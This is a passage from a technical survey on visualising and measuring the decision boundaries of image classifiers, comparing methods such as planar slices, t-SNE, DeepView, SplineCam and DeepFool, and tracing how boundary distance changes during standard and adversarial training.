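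Choosing a better plane helps only partly, because the decision boundary is close in many directions and a plane can contain only two perpendicular ones. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the smallest change to a CIFAR-10 image that altered the network's label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The required change grew slowly, becoming visually noticeable only after about 50 perpendicular directions for a network with standard training and about 20 for an adversarially trained one.

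Paiton and colleagues still use slices to check what happens between the directions they found. One axis points along an adversarial direction, and they choose the other so that the plane contains the most distant boundary point in their sample. They shade the parts of the plane where pixel values would leave the allowed range. Yue and colleagues instead clip these values, which bends the slice and makes distances in the plot inaccurate wherever clipping occurs.

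To compare epochs, a researcher should use the same images, axes, grid and colour scale for every frame, so that any difference between frames comes from the network. This is simple for a plane through three images but harder for a gradient slice, because the gradient changes with the weights. Recomputing the gradient at each epoch changes the plane in every frame, but a fixed plane may contain a strong attack direction at one epoch and miss it at the next. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing only finished networks.

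### What t-SNE keeps

A different approach starts from a large set of images and places all of them on one page. The best-known method is t-SNE, which Van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. It first converts the distances from each point $x_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

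The probability is high for nearby points and almost zero for distant ones. The algorithm chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves the points on the page until a similar set of probabilities, computed from distances on the page, matches the first set as closely as possible.

Because $\sigma_i$ is adjustable, the best layout doesn't depend on the overall scale of the data. If every distance in pixel space doubles, every $\sigma_i$ doubles too, so the probabilities, and therefore the best layout, stay the same. A single cloud that is far from all the others can also become twice as wide in pixel space while its size on the page hardly changes, because almost all of its points' neighbours are inside the cloud.

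Distances and areas in a t-SNE plot do not measure the original data, so a larger cloud of adversarial points need not mean that the attack moved them further. The same doubt applies to Zhang and Meng's plots of the digit 8, where they read an "effective radius" from how widely the attacked images spread in the plot.

If a researcher runs t-SNE separately on each epoch, a cloud's position and size in one frame have no fixed relation to those in the next. The algorithm usually starts from a random layout and can settle into different arrangements, and rotating or reflecting a layout doesn't change how well it matches the original data. Running t-SNE once on all the epochs puts them in one layout, but the distances are still distorted.

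t-SNE does keep neighbours together. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, measured how often a point's 15 nearest neighbours were still its nearest neighbours on the page. On training data, t-SNE did better than every other method they tried on full datasets. It was worse than two competitors at keeping points next to the same parts of the decision boundary. It also has no rule for placing new points or for turning a blank position on the page into an input. Any shaded regions behind a t-SNE plot must therefore come from an additional method, such as copying the label of the nearest plotted point, and they don't show what the network would do between the points.

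### Decision boundary maps and DeepView

To colour the background around the data points, a decision boundary map has to turn positions on the plot back into images. *ShapDBM* (2026) describes the usual construction. A projection $P$ sends each image to a position on the plot, and a second function, the inverse projection, learns to recover the image from its position. The software applies this inverse to every pixel of the map, producing synthetic images at positions away from the data, and colours each pixel according to the network's output on its image.

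The inverse projection takes only two numbers as input, so all the images it produces lie on a two-dimensional surface in pixel space. The map is in effect a curved slice whose shape depends on how the inverse was fitted. The colours correctly show the network's outputs on the synthetic images, but regions of equal area on the map can span very different distances in pixel space. Like a flat slice, the map does not show boundaries that are close to an image but off the surface.

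Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, make the projection depend on the classifier. They measure the distance between two images by walking along the straight line from one to the other in $n$ equal steps, through points $p_0, \dots, p_n$:

$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[(1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, \|p_i - p_{i-1}\|_2\Big]$$

Here $f$ gives the network's class probabilities and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Two images are far apart if the network's output changes a lot along the path between them. Schulz and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.65$ and place the images with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE.

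They then lay a fine grid over the page. For each grid position, they make a synthetic image by averaging stored vectors, one for each plotted image, with the most weight on vectors whose images are nearby on the page. They fit these vectors so that the average at an image's own position is close to that image. The network classifies each synthetic image, and the predicted label sets the colour at that position. The depth of colour depends on the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy usually, but not always, falls as confidence rises.

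Schulz and colleagues tested this on 300 CIFAR-10 images and a 20-layer network with 91.7% accuracy. The map's label matched the network's label for the original image at 99.5% of the positions of images used to fit the inverse projection, but at only 83.3% of the positions of images left out of the fitting. For pictures of clothing, the agreement for left-out images was 95.0%. Small islands in the empty parts of a CIFAR-10 map could therefore easily be errors of the inverse projection.

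Some islands are informative, though. Schulz and colleagues added an FGSM example to their plot, a ship that the network classified as a car, and it landed in a small "car" island surrounded by "ship". The synthetic images from inside the island still looked like ships. This is evidence that the network mislabels a range of similar images, not just one, but the island's area on the plot doesn't show how large that range is in pixel space.

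DeepView's distance also causes a problem for studying confidence during training, because it can move two classes apart in the plot even when the images and the decision boundary have not changed. Suppose two images in a two-class problem have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the same class. If the probability falls steadily along the line between them and the steps are small, the network contributes about 0.29 to their distance before weighting. If a lower temperature changes the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001, the contribution rises to about 1.07.

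A decision boundary map can avoid this if its projection uses only the images' pixels. The researcher fits the projection and its inverse once, keeps the same synthetic images for every epoch, and recolours the map with each new set of weights. The frames can then be compared across epochs as well as those of a fixed slice.

### DeepVisualInsight

Yang and colleagues designed DeepVisualInsight to visualise sequences of epochs. It draws the network's feature space rather than pixel space. An image's features are the 512 numbers that an 18-layer network computes just before its final layer. For each saved epoch, an autoencoder, which is a small additional network, learns to compress these features to a position on the page and to expand a position back into features. To colour a position, the software expands it into features and applies the classifier's final layer to them.

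The autoencoder for epoch $t$ minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{umap}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_t$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{umap}}$ keeps neighbours together, for both training images and synthetic boundary points. The software makes each boundary point by blending two images from different predicted classes and searching for a blend where the classes nearly tie. This term is meant to keep each image near the same parts of the boundary on the page as in feature space.

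The reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises the difference between the original features and the features recovered from the page. It weights errors more heavily in features that strongly affect the two highest logits, because those errors are more likely to change the label or move the boundary.

The last term applies from the second epoch onwards. Each new autoencoder starts from the previous one's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ multiplies the squared change in those weights by the average share of nearest neighbours that the images have kept since the previous epoch. The term therefore restricts changes to the layout more when most images still have the same neighbours than when the network has rearranged its features.

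The software rescales the logits at each position so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then paints the position white if the top two differ by at most 0.1. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises confidence but doesn't change the rescaled values, so the white boundary strips stay the same width. Outside the strips, the depth of colour shows confidence.

Yang and colleagues checked the result by measuring how many nearest neighbours and nearest boundary points stayed the same on the page, and how often the label stayed the same after compression and expansion. They also computed the correlation between how many neighbours an image had kept since the last epoch and how far it had moved on the page. This correlation should be negative, because images in stable surroundings shouldn't move much. On CIFAR-10 test images it was −0.498 with the full method, −0.460 without the temporal term,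 and −0.448 for a version of UMAP that also reused earlier weights. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of about −0.5 leaves much of the movement on the page unexplained.

The method is fast enough to use on a whole dataset. Fitting one CIFAR-10 autoencoder took about 13 minutes. On 1,000 images, the method took 20 seconds, while DeepView took nearly 22 minutes and could not handle many more images.

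Yang and colleagues' main illustration follows adversarial training on CIFAR-10 through three stages. It shows one test image of a cat and the ten nearest adversarial points, which are labelled "dog". The adversarial points gradually move into the region the network classifies as dog, and the cat moves there with them. Over the same stages, accuracy on adversarial points rose from 51.3% to 67.8% and then 68.8%, while clean test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.3% and then 89.9%. The picture suggests how this trade-off could arise for that cat, but the accuracies are the evidence that it exists, since anyone can find a single image that follows the average trend.

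Another example used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images mislabelled. Correctly labelled images moved into their class's decision region within a few epochs, but many mislabelled ones stayed in the region of their original class until late in training.

Neither example measures distance in pixels, and Nar and colleagues' experiments showed that distance between features does not reliably indicate pixel distance. An image can therefore become easier to attack even as it moves away from the boundary in the drawing. The temporal term can also smooth over a sudden change in the network.

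### Tools for following single images

*ATVis* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines several views of adversarial training in one interactive program. One view is a t-SNE plot of the features at each epoch, which has the limits described above. Another uses the original pixel space. The user selects an image, and the program finds its ten nearest neighbours from the same class and ten from other classes. It draws the decision boundary as a thick ring, with the selected image's class outside it and all other classes inside. The gap between an image and the ring shows the image's distance from the boundary, which the program estimates by running an attack.

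The ring does not show the real boundary's shape, but the gap has the same meaning at every epoch, unlike distances in t-SNE or DeepView. Zhu and colleagues also plot the estimated distance for a single image over the epochs, next to the number of PGD steps needed to change its label, and mark the epochs at which the network misclassifies the clean image.

A bar chart can show confidence without a map of decision regions. The interactive article *A Visual Tour to Empirical Neural Network Robustness* has a bar chart of the class probabilities for one CIFAR-10 image, which changes as the reader moves through the training epochs. The network labels the default image, a cat, correctly in most late epochs but labels it a frog at epoch 96. The label of a deer image switches among cat, dog, bird and deer during the last ten epochs. Frames from just two epochs could therefore suggest a trend where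 there is only fluctuation, so a sequence should include many epochs, ideally from several runs.

### Exact partitions with SplineCam

Grids can miss regions thinner than the gap between their points, but this error is avoidable for ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces with flat sides, one for each pattern of active neurons. Within each piece, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *SplineCam* (2023) introduced a way to compute these pieces exactly on a chosen plane.

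The idea is easiest to see on a small network with plane coordinates $u$ and $v$ and the signed logit margin

$$m(u,v) = \text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(v) - 1$$

The neurons switch on at the lines $u=0$ and $v=0$, which cut the plane into four quarters. When both neurons are active, the margin is $u+v-1$, so the boundary is the line $u+v=1$. When only the first is active, the boundary is $u=1$, and when only the second is active, it is $v=1$. When neither is active, the margin is −1 everywhere, so there is no boundary. Joining the three straight parts gives the full boundary, a bent line, without classifying any grid points.

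In a deeper network, the software repeats the cutting layer by layer. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer are linear functions of position, so any cut a new neuron adds is straight. After the last layer, the software finds the line in each piece where the two highest logits tie.

The gradient of the gap between two logits is constant within each piece, so the pieces can also show how steeply the gap changes. In the small example, this steepness is $\sqrt{2}$ when both neurons are active, 1 when one is, and 0 when neither is. Shading each piece by its steepness would show steepness separately from confidence, which most of the other pictures cannot do. On a slice through a real network's input space, however, the shading would show only the steepness along the plane, and the full gradient may be much larger.

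According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), SplineCam can handle networks of industrial size, typically on a bounded plane such as one through three training images. Extending it efficiently to slices with more dimensions remains an open problem. Because SplineCam computes boundaries exactly, it avoids the errors of sampling on a grid, but it still misses boundaries that lie just outside the plane. It also requires a piecewise-linear network, so it doesn't apply exactly to networks with smooth activation functions.

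### Which questions each method can answer

| Method | Where is the boundary near an image? | How confident is the network there? | Are epochs comparable? | How far did an attack move the images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar slice | Within the plane, to the precision of the grid | Yes, if shaded by confidence | Yes, with a fixed plane, grid and colour scale | Only along the two axes |
| SplineCam | Exactly, within the plane | Yes, computed from the logits | Yes, with a fixed plane | Only along the two axes |
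| t-SNE | No | Only at plotted images, if coloured by confidence | Not if fitted separately | No |
| Decision boundary map | Only on the surface of synthetic images | Yes, for the synthetic images | Yes, if the projection ignores the network and stays fixed | No |
| DeepView | Only on the surface of synthetic images | Approximately, through entropy | No, because the distances depend on the network | No |
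| DeepVisualInsight | Approximately, in feature space | Approximately | Partly, for layout but not for pixel distances | No |
| ATVis ring view | Gives an estimated distance but no shape | No | Yes, if the attack settings stay fixed | No |

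## How boundary distance and the spread of adversarial points are measured

A two-dimensional slice of input space can miss the nearest decision boundary because the shortest path to it usually leaves the plane. Researchers therefore measure boundary distance by searching the full input space, but for most networks the search gives only a bound on the distance.

### Upper and lower bounds

Finding the boundary is easy within one linear piece of a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that verifying the robustness of a general ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) explains, drawing on Katz and colleagues,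 that a fast method for finding the worst change to an input would also solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once.

Weng and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest $\ell_1$ distance is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of it, where $n$ is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. These are worst-case results, so the problem may be much easier for some trained networks.

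The size of the change made by a successful attack is an upper bound on the boundary distance. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) stresses that a failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe.

A lower bound on boundary distance requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the label. One common method replaces each ReLU with the region between straight lines above and below its graph. The resulting set of outputs includes every output the network can produce within the budget, plus some that it can't. If none of these outputs gives a different label, the boundary distance is at least the budget.

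Comparing bounds across epochs can be misleading. Suppose the lower and upper bounds on the distance are 0.1 and 0.3 at one epoch, and 0.05 and 0.2 at a later one. Both bounds have fallen, but the true distance could have risen from 0.12 to 0.18.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that if the boundary computed from an input's own linear piece is nearer than the edge of that piece, the computed distance is exact. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound. In the two-neuron example used for SplineCam, with margin $\text{ReLU}(u)+\text{ReLU}(v)-1$, the point (0.6, 0.6) is 0.14 from the line $u+v=1$ and 0.6 from the edge of its piece, so 0.14 is exact. The point (2, 0.1) is 0.1 from the edge of its piece and 0.78 from the same line extended past that edge, so the method guarantees only that the boundary is at least 0.1 away.

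### DeepFool

The best-known way to get an upper bound is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed as a way to quantify the robustness of deep classifiers. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out the update for several classes. If $\hat{y}$ is the original label and $x_t$ the current point, the attacker first chooses the rival class with the smallest estimated distance:

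$$\ell = \arg\min_{k \ne \hat{y}} \frac{|z_k(x_t) - z_{\hat{y}}(x_t)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x_t) - \nabla z_{\hat{y}}(x_t)\|_2}$$

With $w = \nabla z_\ell(x_t) - \nabla z_{\hat{y}}(x_t)$, the next point is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{|z_\ell(x_t) - z_{\hat{y}}(x_t)|}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Take a linear classifier with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and logits of $3u+4v$ for cat, 0 for dog and $2u+4v-1$ for truck. At (2, 1) the logits are 10, 0 and 7, so the label is cat. The gap to truck is 3 and its gradient has length 1, so the truck boundary is 3 away. The gap to dog is 10, but its gradient has length 5, so the dog boundary is 2 away. DeepFool therefore moves toward the dog boundary, even though truck has the second-highest logit. With $w = (-3, -4)$, the step is $\frac{10}{25}w = (-1.2, -1.6)$. The new point is (0.8, −0.6), where cat and dog tie at 0 and truck is at −1.8. In practice, the attacker goes slightly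 past the boundary to make the label change.

DeepFool finds the exact distance in one step for a linear classifier. For a network, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that it is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the smallest change. In the two-neuron network, for example, the first step from (2, 0.1) leads to (1.45, −0.45), where the second neuron has switched off and the gradient has changed. The second step reaches the boundary at (1, −0.45), which is 1.14 from the start. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1.005, so DeepFool's answer is about 14% too long. The margin of this network never changes by more than $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.78. Together, the two methods place the distance between 0.78 and 1.14.

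### Stronger attacks

Later attacks search for shorter changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises a weighted sum of the change's length and a penalty for failing to fool the network. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that CW is slow because it has to tune the weighting. DDN avoids this tuning by looking for a wrong label within a fixed $\ell_2$ length and gradually reducing the length. The 2021 paper proposes FMN, which extends DDN's approach to other norms. According to *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) builds on DeepFool's geometric idea but uses more complex projections and stays close to the boundary.

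*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares the average $\ell_2$ length of the changes that several attacks found:

| Data and training | DeepFool | CW | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial in $\ell_\infty$ | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, adversarial in $\ell_2$ | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
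| CIFAR-10, adversarial in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in $\ell_2$ | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's distances are about a third longer than FAB's for all three networks, so they give a fair idea of the networks' relative robustness. On MNIST, adversarial training in the $\ell_\infty$ norm appears to more than quadruple the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary when measured with DeepFool, but the increase is only 12% when measured with FAB. Because DeepFool's error depends on the network, it could also change during training, so it is worth checking a trend in DeepFool distances with a second attack at several epochs.

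### Solving for points on the boundary

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measure boundary distance by solving an optimisation problem. They search for the point closest to the image where two chosen classes tie and no other class scores higher, which they call the closest flip point. Their 12-layer network distinguished CIFAR-10 ships from planes with 84% test accuracy, using 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that summarise patterns at different scales) instead of raw pixels.

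An optimiser can get stuck at a point that isn't the closest, so these distances are also, strictly speaking, upper bounds. But several optimisers almost always agreed, and one type found closer points for fewer than 5% of images.

The first-order estimate (margin divided by steepness) was shorter than these distances by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and, for some images further away, by a factor of 20 or more. The slope at the image was therefore much steeper than the average slope on the way to the boundary. The direction of the gradient was more useful. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along it until the label changed, the distance was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of images, however, this search left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary.

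An attack with a fixed budget is a poor way to measure distance to the decision boundary, because the budget mostly determines how far the attack moves a point, wherever the boundary is. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a loss-maximising attack moved one image by 0.494, although its closest flip point was only 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so an attack with the same budget would fail.

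### The boundary in other directions

Two images can have the same boundary distance but very different surroundings. One might be vulnerable in a single direction and the other in hundreds. Paiton and colleagues' search for successive perpendicular directions measures this difference. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found 50 directions for each. From the distances, they calculated how much accuracy would remain if an attacker could use only one of those directions:

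| $\ell_2$ budget | Standard training: 1st direction | Standard training: 10th direction | Adversarial training: 1st direction | Adversarial training: 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

At a budget of 0.25, blocking the nine most dangerous directions would hardly help the network with standard training. The adversarially trained network has a more distant boundary, and more of its remaining vulnerability lies in the first few directions.

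Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends, using 50 of the images and 10 directions for each. This calculation needs second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at the edges of their linear pieces, so the team trained networks with a smooth activation function. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. In both networks, the boundary bent more within the directions found by the attack than within random ones. Changing the architecture made much less difference than changing the training method. The team trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, although repeated runs on MNIST gave similar results.

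### Sampling around one image

Another approach is to count how many nearby points the network misclassifies. Random sampling rarely finds them, because random noise seldom crosses the boundary. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network’s Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, therefore use an attack to decide where to sample.

The researchers first generate at least 80 to 100 adversarial points from one image, all with the same wrong label. For each pixel, they record the lowest and highest values among these points, then build a box from the widest of these ranges. They draw 1,000 images from the box and classify them with the attacked network and with others that have the same architecture but different starting weights.

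The main example uses an MNIST image of the digit 1 and ten small convolutional networks. In a box built from FGSM points across 375 pixels, the attacked network misclassified 91.5% of the samples, while the other nine misclassified none. In a box built from an attack that changes only a few pixels, but by large amounts, each of the ten networks misclassified between 48% and 97% of the samples. In a box built from CW points, the attacked network misclassified none of the samples, but two of the other networks misclassified over 99%. A box contains combinations of pixel values that the attack never tried and leaves out many of the attack's smaller changes, so it can miss the region it was meant to capture.

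This method shows that an attack's few hundred outputs can belong to a much larger set of misclassified images. It doesn't measure the share of all nearby images that are misclassified, because the attack determined the box. The size of the neighbourhood is also unclear. The paper reports $\ell_2$ changes of up to 288 for a CIFAR-10 image, but two such images can be at most 55.4 apart if pixel values are between 0 and 1.

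Because the logits of these networks are continuous, every misclassified point is surrounded by a small ball of points with the same wrong label, unless two classes tie exactly. The adversarial regions therefore have as many dimensions as the input space, however small they are. This contradicts Shu and colleagues' conjecture that the regions have fewer dimensions than the input space and therefore no probability mass.

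### The volume of a band around the boundary

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure the amount of boundary in a chosen part of the input space by drawing random points there and calculating the share that lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the boundary. For small $\epsilon$, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area. In a unit square, for example, the points within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1 cover an area of 0.02, while those within 0.01 of a winding boundary of length 3 cover about 0.06.

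For each measurement, Burfitt and colleagues took a single FGSM step from each of 100,000 points, with budgets from 0.0003 to 0.003, all smaller than the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values. If FGSM misses a nearby boundary, the point counts as outside the band, so the result is a lower bound on the volume. They sampled the points in boxes around training images and around places where the straight line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary. They also tried sampling the whole space of possible images, but omitted those results as too noisy.

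Ten networks were trained at each of several rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume around training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

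These experiments concern accuracy, not confidence or robust accuracy. The volume can also stay the same while an image becomes easier to attack. For example, moving a flat boundary from 0.1 to 0.05 away from an image halves the boundary distance but may not change the boundary's area within the surrounding box.

### Three meanings of "spread"

When an attack moves a group of points, "spread" could mean how far they move from their original positions, how widely they scatter around their own mean, or how far they land from the correct decision region. These measures can give conflicting results even for four points in a plane.

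Suppose the originals are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the correct region is everything to the left of the vertical line $u=2$. Here are the average distances after three possible movements:

| Movement | From the originals | From their own mean | From the correct region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All points 3 to the right | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each point 3 outwards | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
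| Each point 1 inwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the points outwards takes them as far from their originals as moving them to the right. It produces four times as much scatter as the rightward movement, but on average the points land only half as far from the correct region. Moving them inwards reduces the scatter to zero. A wide cloud of attacked points therefore doesn't show that the attack moved them far or succeeded, even in a plot that preserves distances.

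The distance from the correct region is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires another search for the boundary, starting from the adversarial point. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's example, the attack moved the image by 0.494. If the closest flip point was indeed 0.178 from the original image, everything nearer than that was in the correct region, so the adversarial point was at most 0.316 from that region.

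A fixed budget limits how far any point can move from its original in input space. At the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, no CIFAR-10 image can move more than $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74, in the $\ell_2$ norm. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget unless the gradient there is zero or the new value would leave the allowed range, so the distance moved is nearly the same at every epoch, however vulnerable the network becomes.

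The budget sets no such fixed limit in a hidden layer. As the weights grow, the same small change in pixels can cause a larger change in features, even if the predictions stay the same. For example, if a ReLU layer's weights and biases double and the next layer's weights halve, every distance between features in the first layer doubles, but the logits, confidence and decision boundary don't change. Anyone measuring spread in features should therefore divide it by a typical distance between clean images in the same layer at the same epoch.

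### Vanishing gradients at late epochs

Several of these measurements rely on the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as confidence rises. In networks trained for many epochs past their best test loss, Burfitt and colleagues found that points far from the boundary increasingly had tiny gradients, many of which the computer rounded to exactly zero. FGSM then became much less effective, except at points chosen close to the training data.

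A point whose gradient is exactly zero counts as a failed attack, even if the boundary is close. Suppose FGSM fools a network on 600 of 1,000 images at an early epoch. If 180 of those 600 later have zero gradients, the count would fall to 420 and the network would appear to have become more robust, even if the boundary hadn't moved.

This error biases the results against the claim that vulnerability grows during training. Zero gradients can't explain a rise in FGSM's success rate, but they might explain a plateau or a fall late in training. Burfitt and colleagues don't report how many gradients were zero, so it isn't clear how often this affects ordinary test images. High confidence alone isn't enough to produce a zero gradient, because softmax probabilities round to zero only at very large logit margins.

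A researcher can check for the problem by counting zero gradients at each epoch. DeepFool avoids zero gradients caused by the loss when it uses logits instead. Burfitt and colleagues use a method that needs no gradients. They find a boundary point between two images of different classes by repeatedly halving the line between them, using only the predicted labels. This gives an upper bound on the boundary distance at any epoch, though usually a very loose one.

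## What happens to the boundary from epoch to epoch

Zhang, Meng and colleagues report robust accuracy by epoch, but this can change simply because ordinary accuracy has changed. Mickisch and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2020 by measuring the distance to the boundary after every epoch. They knew of nobody who had done so before.

### The boundary under standard training

They used cross-entropy loss to train convolutional networks and dense networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Their fullest results cover the first 40 epochs of a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. After each epoch, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images and averaged the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms of the changes it found. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried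 again until the label changed.

Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance rose sharply during the first epoch and then declined. Most of the decline came early, while the test error was still falling, but the distance kept shrinking after accuracy had almost stopped changing. The pattern was the same under both norms, and training images were about as far from the boundary as test images. A dense network on MNIST showed a smaller decline, even though its error was close to zero within a few epochs.

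Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it also shrank during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy penalises these mistakes, so training pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images to get them onto the correct side. Once the boundary passes an image, that image counts as correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary, so it lowers the group's average distance. For example, if 90 correct images have an average distance of 1 and five newly corrected ones join them at 0.1, the average falls to about 0.95, although the distances of the original 90 have not changed.

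This change of membership can't explain the whole decline. The overall average includes both correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it doesn't change when an image moves from one group to the other. The distances of correctly classified images also fell more broadly than the newly correct images could explain.

### Overfitting, capacity and adversarial training

Overfitting probably doesn't explain why the distance to the boundary shrank. Mickisch and colleagues point out that overfitting would normally raise the test error, which was falling as the distance shrank. They also doubt that the networks were too small to be accurate and keep the boundary far away at the same time, because the same architectures behaved differently under adversarial training.

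That experiment replaced half the images in each batch with PGD points and kept the cross-entropy loss. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary again jumped in the first epoch, but then stayed relatively high and declined only slightly, starting later. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the $\ell_2$ distance was nearly twice as large as under standard training. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary.

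The argument against limited capacity is weaker than the one against overfitting. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so a network that keeps its boundary further from the images has not necessarily achieved high accuracy as well. The experiment shows that using cross-entropy doesn't by itself force the boundary steadily closer to the images. Whether confidence matters is still unclear, because adversarial training may also have lowered confidence, which Mickisch and colleagues didn't track.

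*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a different account, in which the boundary first moves, usually quickly, very close to the low-dimensional surface that contains the training images. It then slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. This account fits the finding that boundaries end up close to natural images, but it doesn't obviously explain why the distance between them shrinks after the first epoch. If the dimples deepened throughout standard training, that distance should grow.

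### How far to trust the decline

All the distances in the study are upper bounds, and the quality of the bounds may have changed during training. Mickisch and colleagues write DeepFool in terms of softmax probabilities instead of logits. If their code did the same, the error would grow with confidence. For two classes, extending the probabilities in a straight line puts the boundary at an estimated distance of

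$$\frac{\sinh(m)}{\|\nabla m\|_2} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_2}$$

At a margin of 6, the first estimate is about 34 times the second. This kind of error would make the measured distances grow as confidence rose, so it can't explain why they fell.

The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable. In the earlier comparison with FAB, DeepFool's error on MNIST was much larger for the adversarially trained networks than for the standard one, so that error could account for some of the apparent benefit. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with other strong attacks or with formal lower bounds.

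The study is also a preprint marked as work in progress. Its abstract mentions CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 results and architecture details were left for a later version, so its evidence comes from two sets of small, simple images.

### Robustness that appears late

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports that standard training can eventually make networks more robust. "Grokking" usually means that a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. The paper reports a similar delay for attacked images and calls it delayed robustness.

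The researchers attacked the test images repeatedly during training, using PGD with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20 and 10 steps per attack, or 100 on MNIST. One network had four layers of 200 neurons and trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Its accuracy under attack began to rise about 10,000 updates into a run of 100,000. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack also began to rise after about 10,000 updates, and by 200,000 it almost equaled clean accuracy.

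They link the improvement in robustness to the linear pieces of the network. To measure how finely these pieces divide the space near an image, they usually choose 25 random perpendicular directions and step 0.005 each way along each one, which gives 50 points. They pass the points through the network and count the neurons that are active for some points and inactive for others. The count typically falls at first, rises until the network fits its training data, and then falls again. The second fall starts before robustness improves.

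*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) had already found a pattern like the first two phases on MNIST, where the distance from an input to the nearest edge of a linear piece first grew and then shrank. This pattern resembles the curve in Mickisch and colleagues' study, but most of these edges are not decision boundaries. A linear classifier has no such edges, yet its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close to an image.

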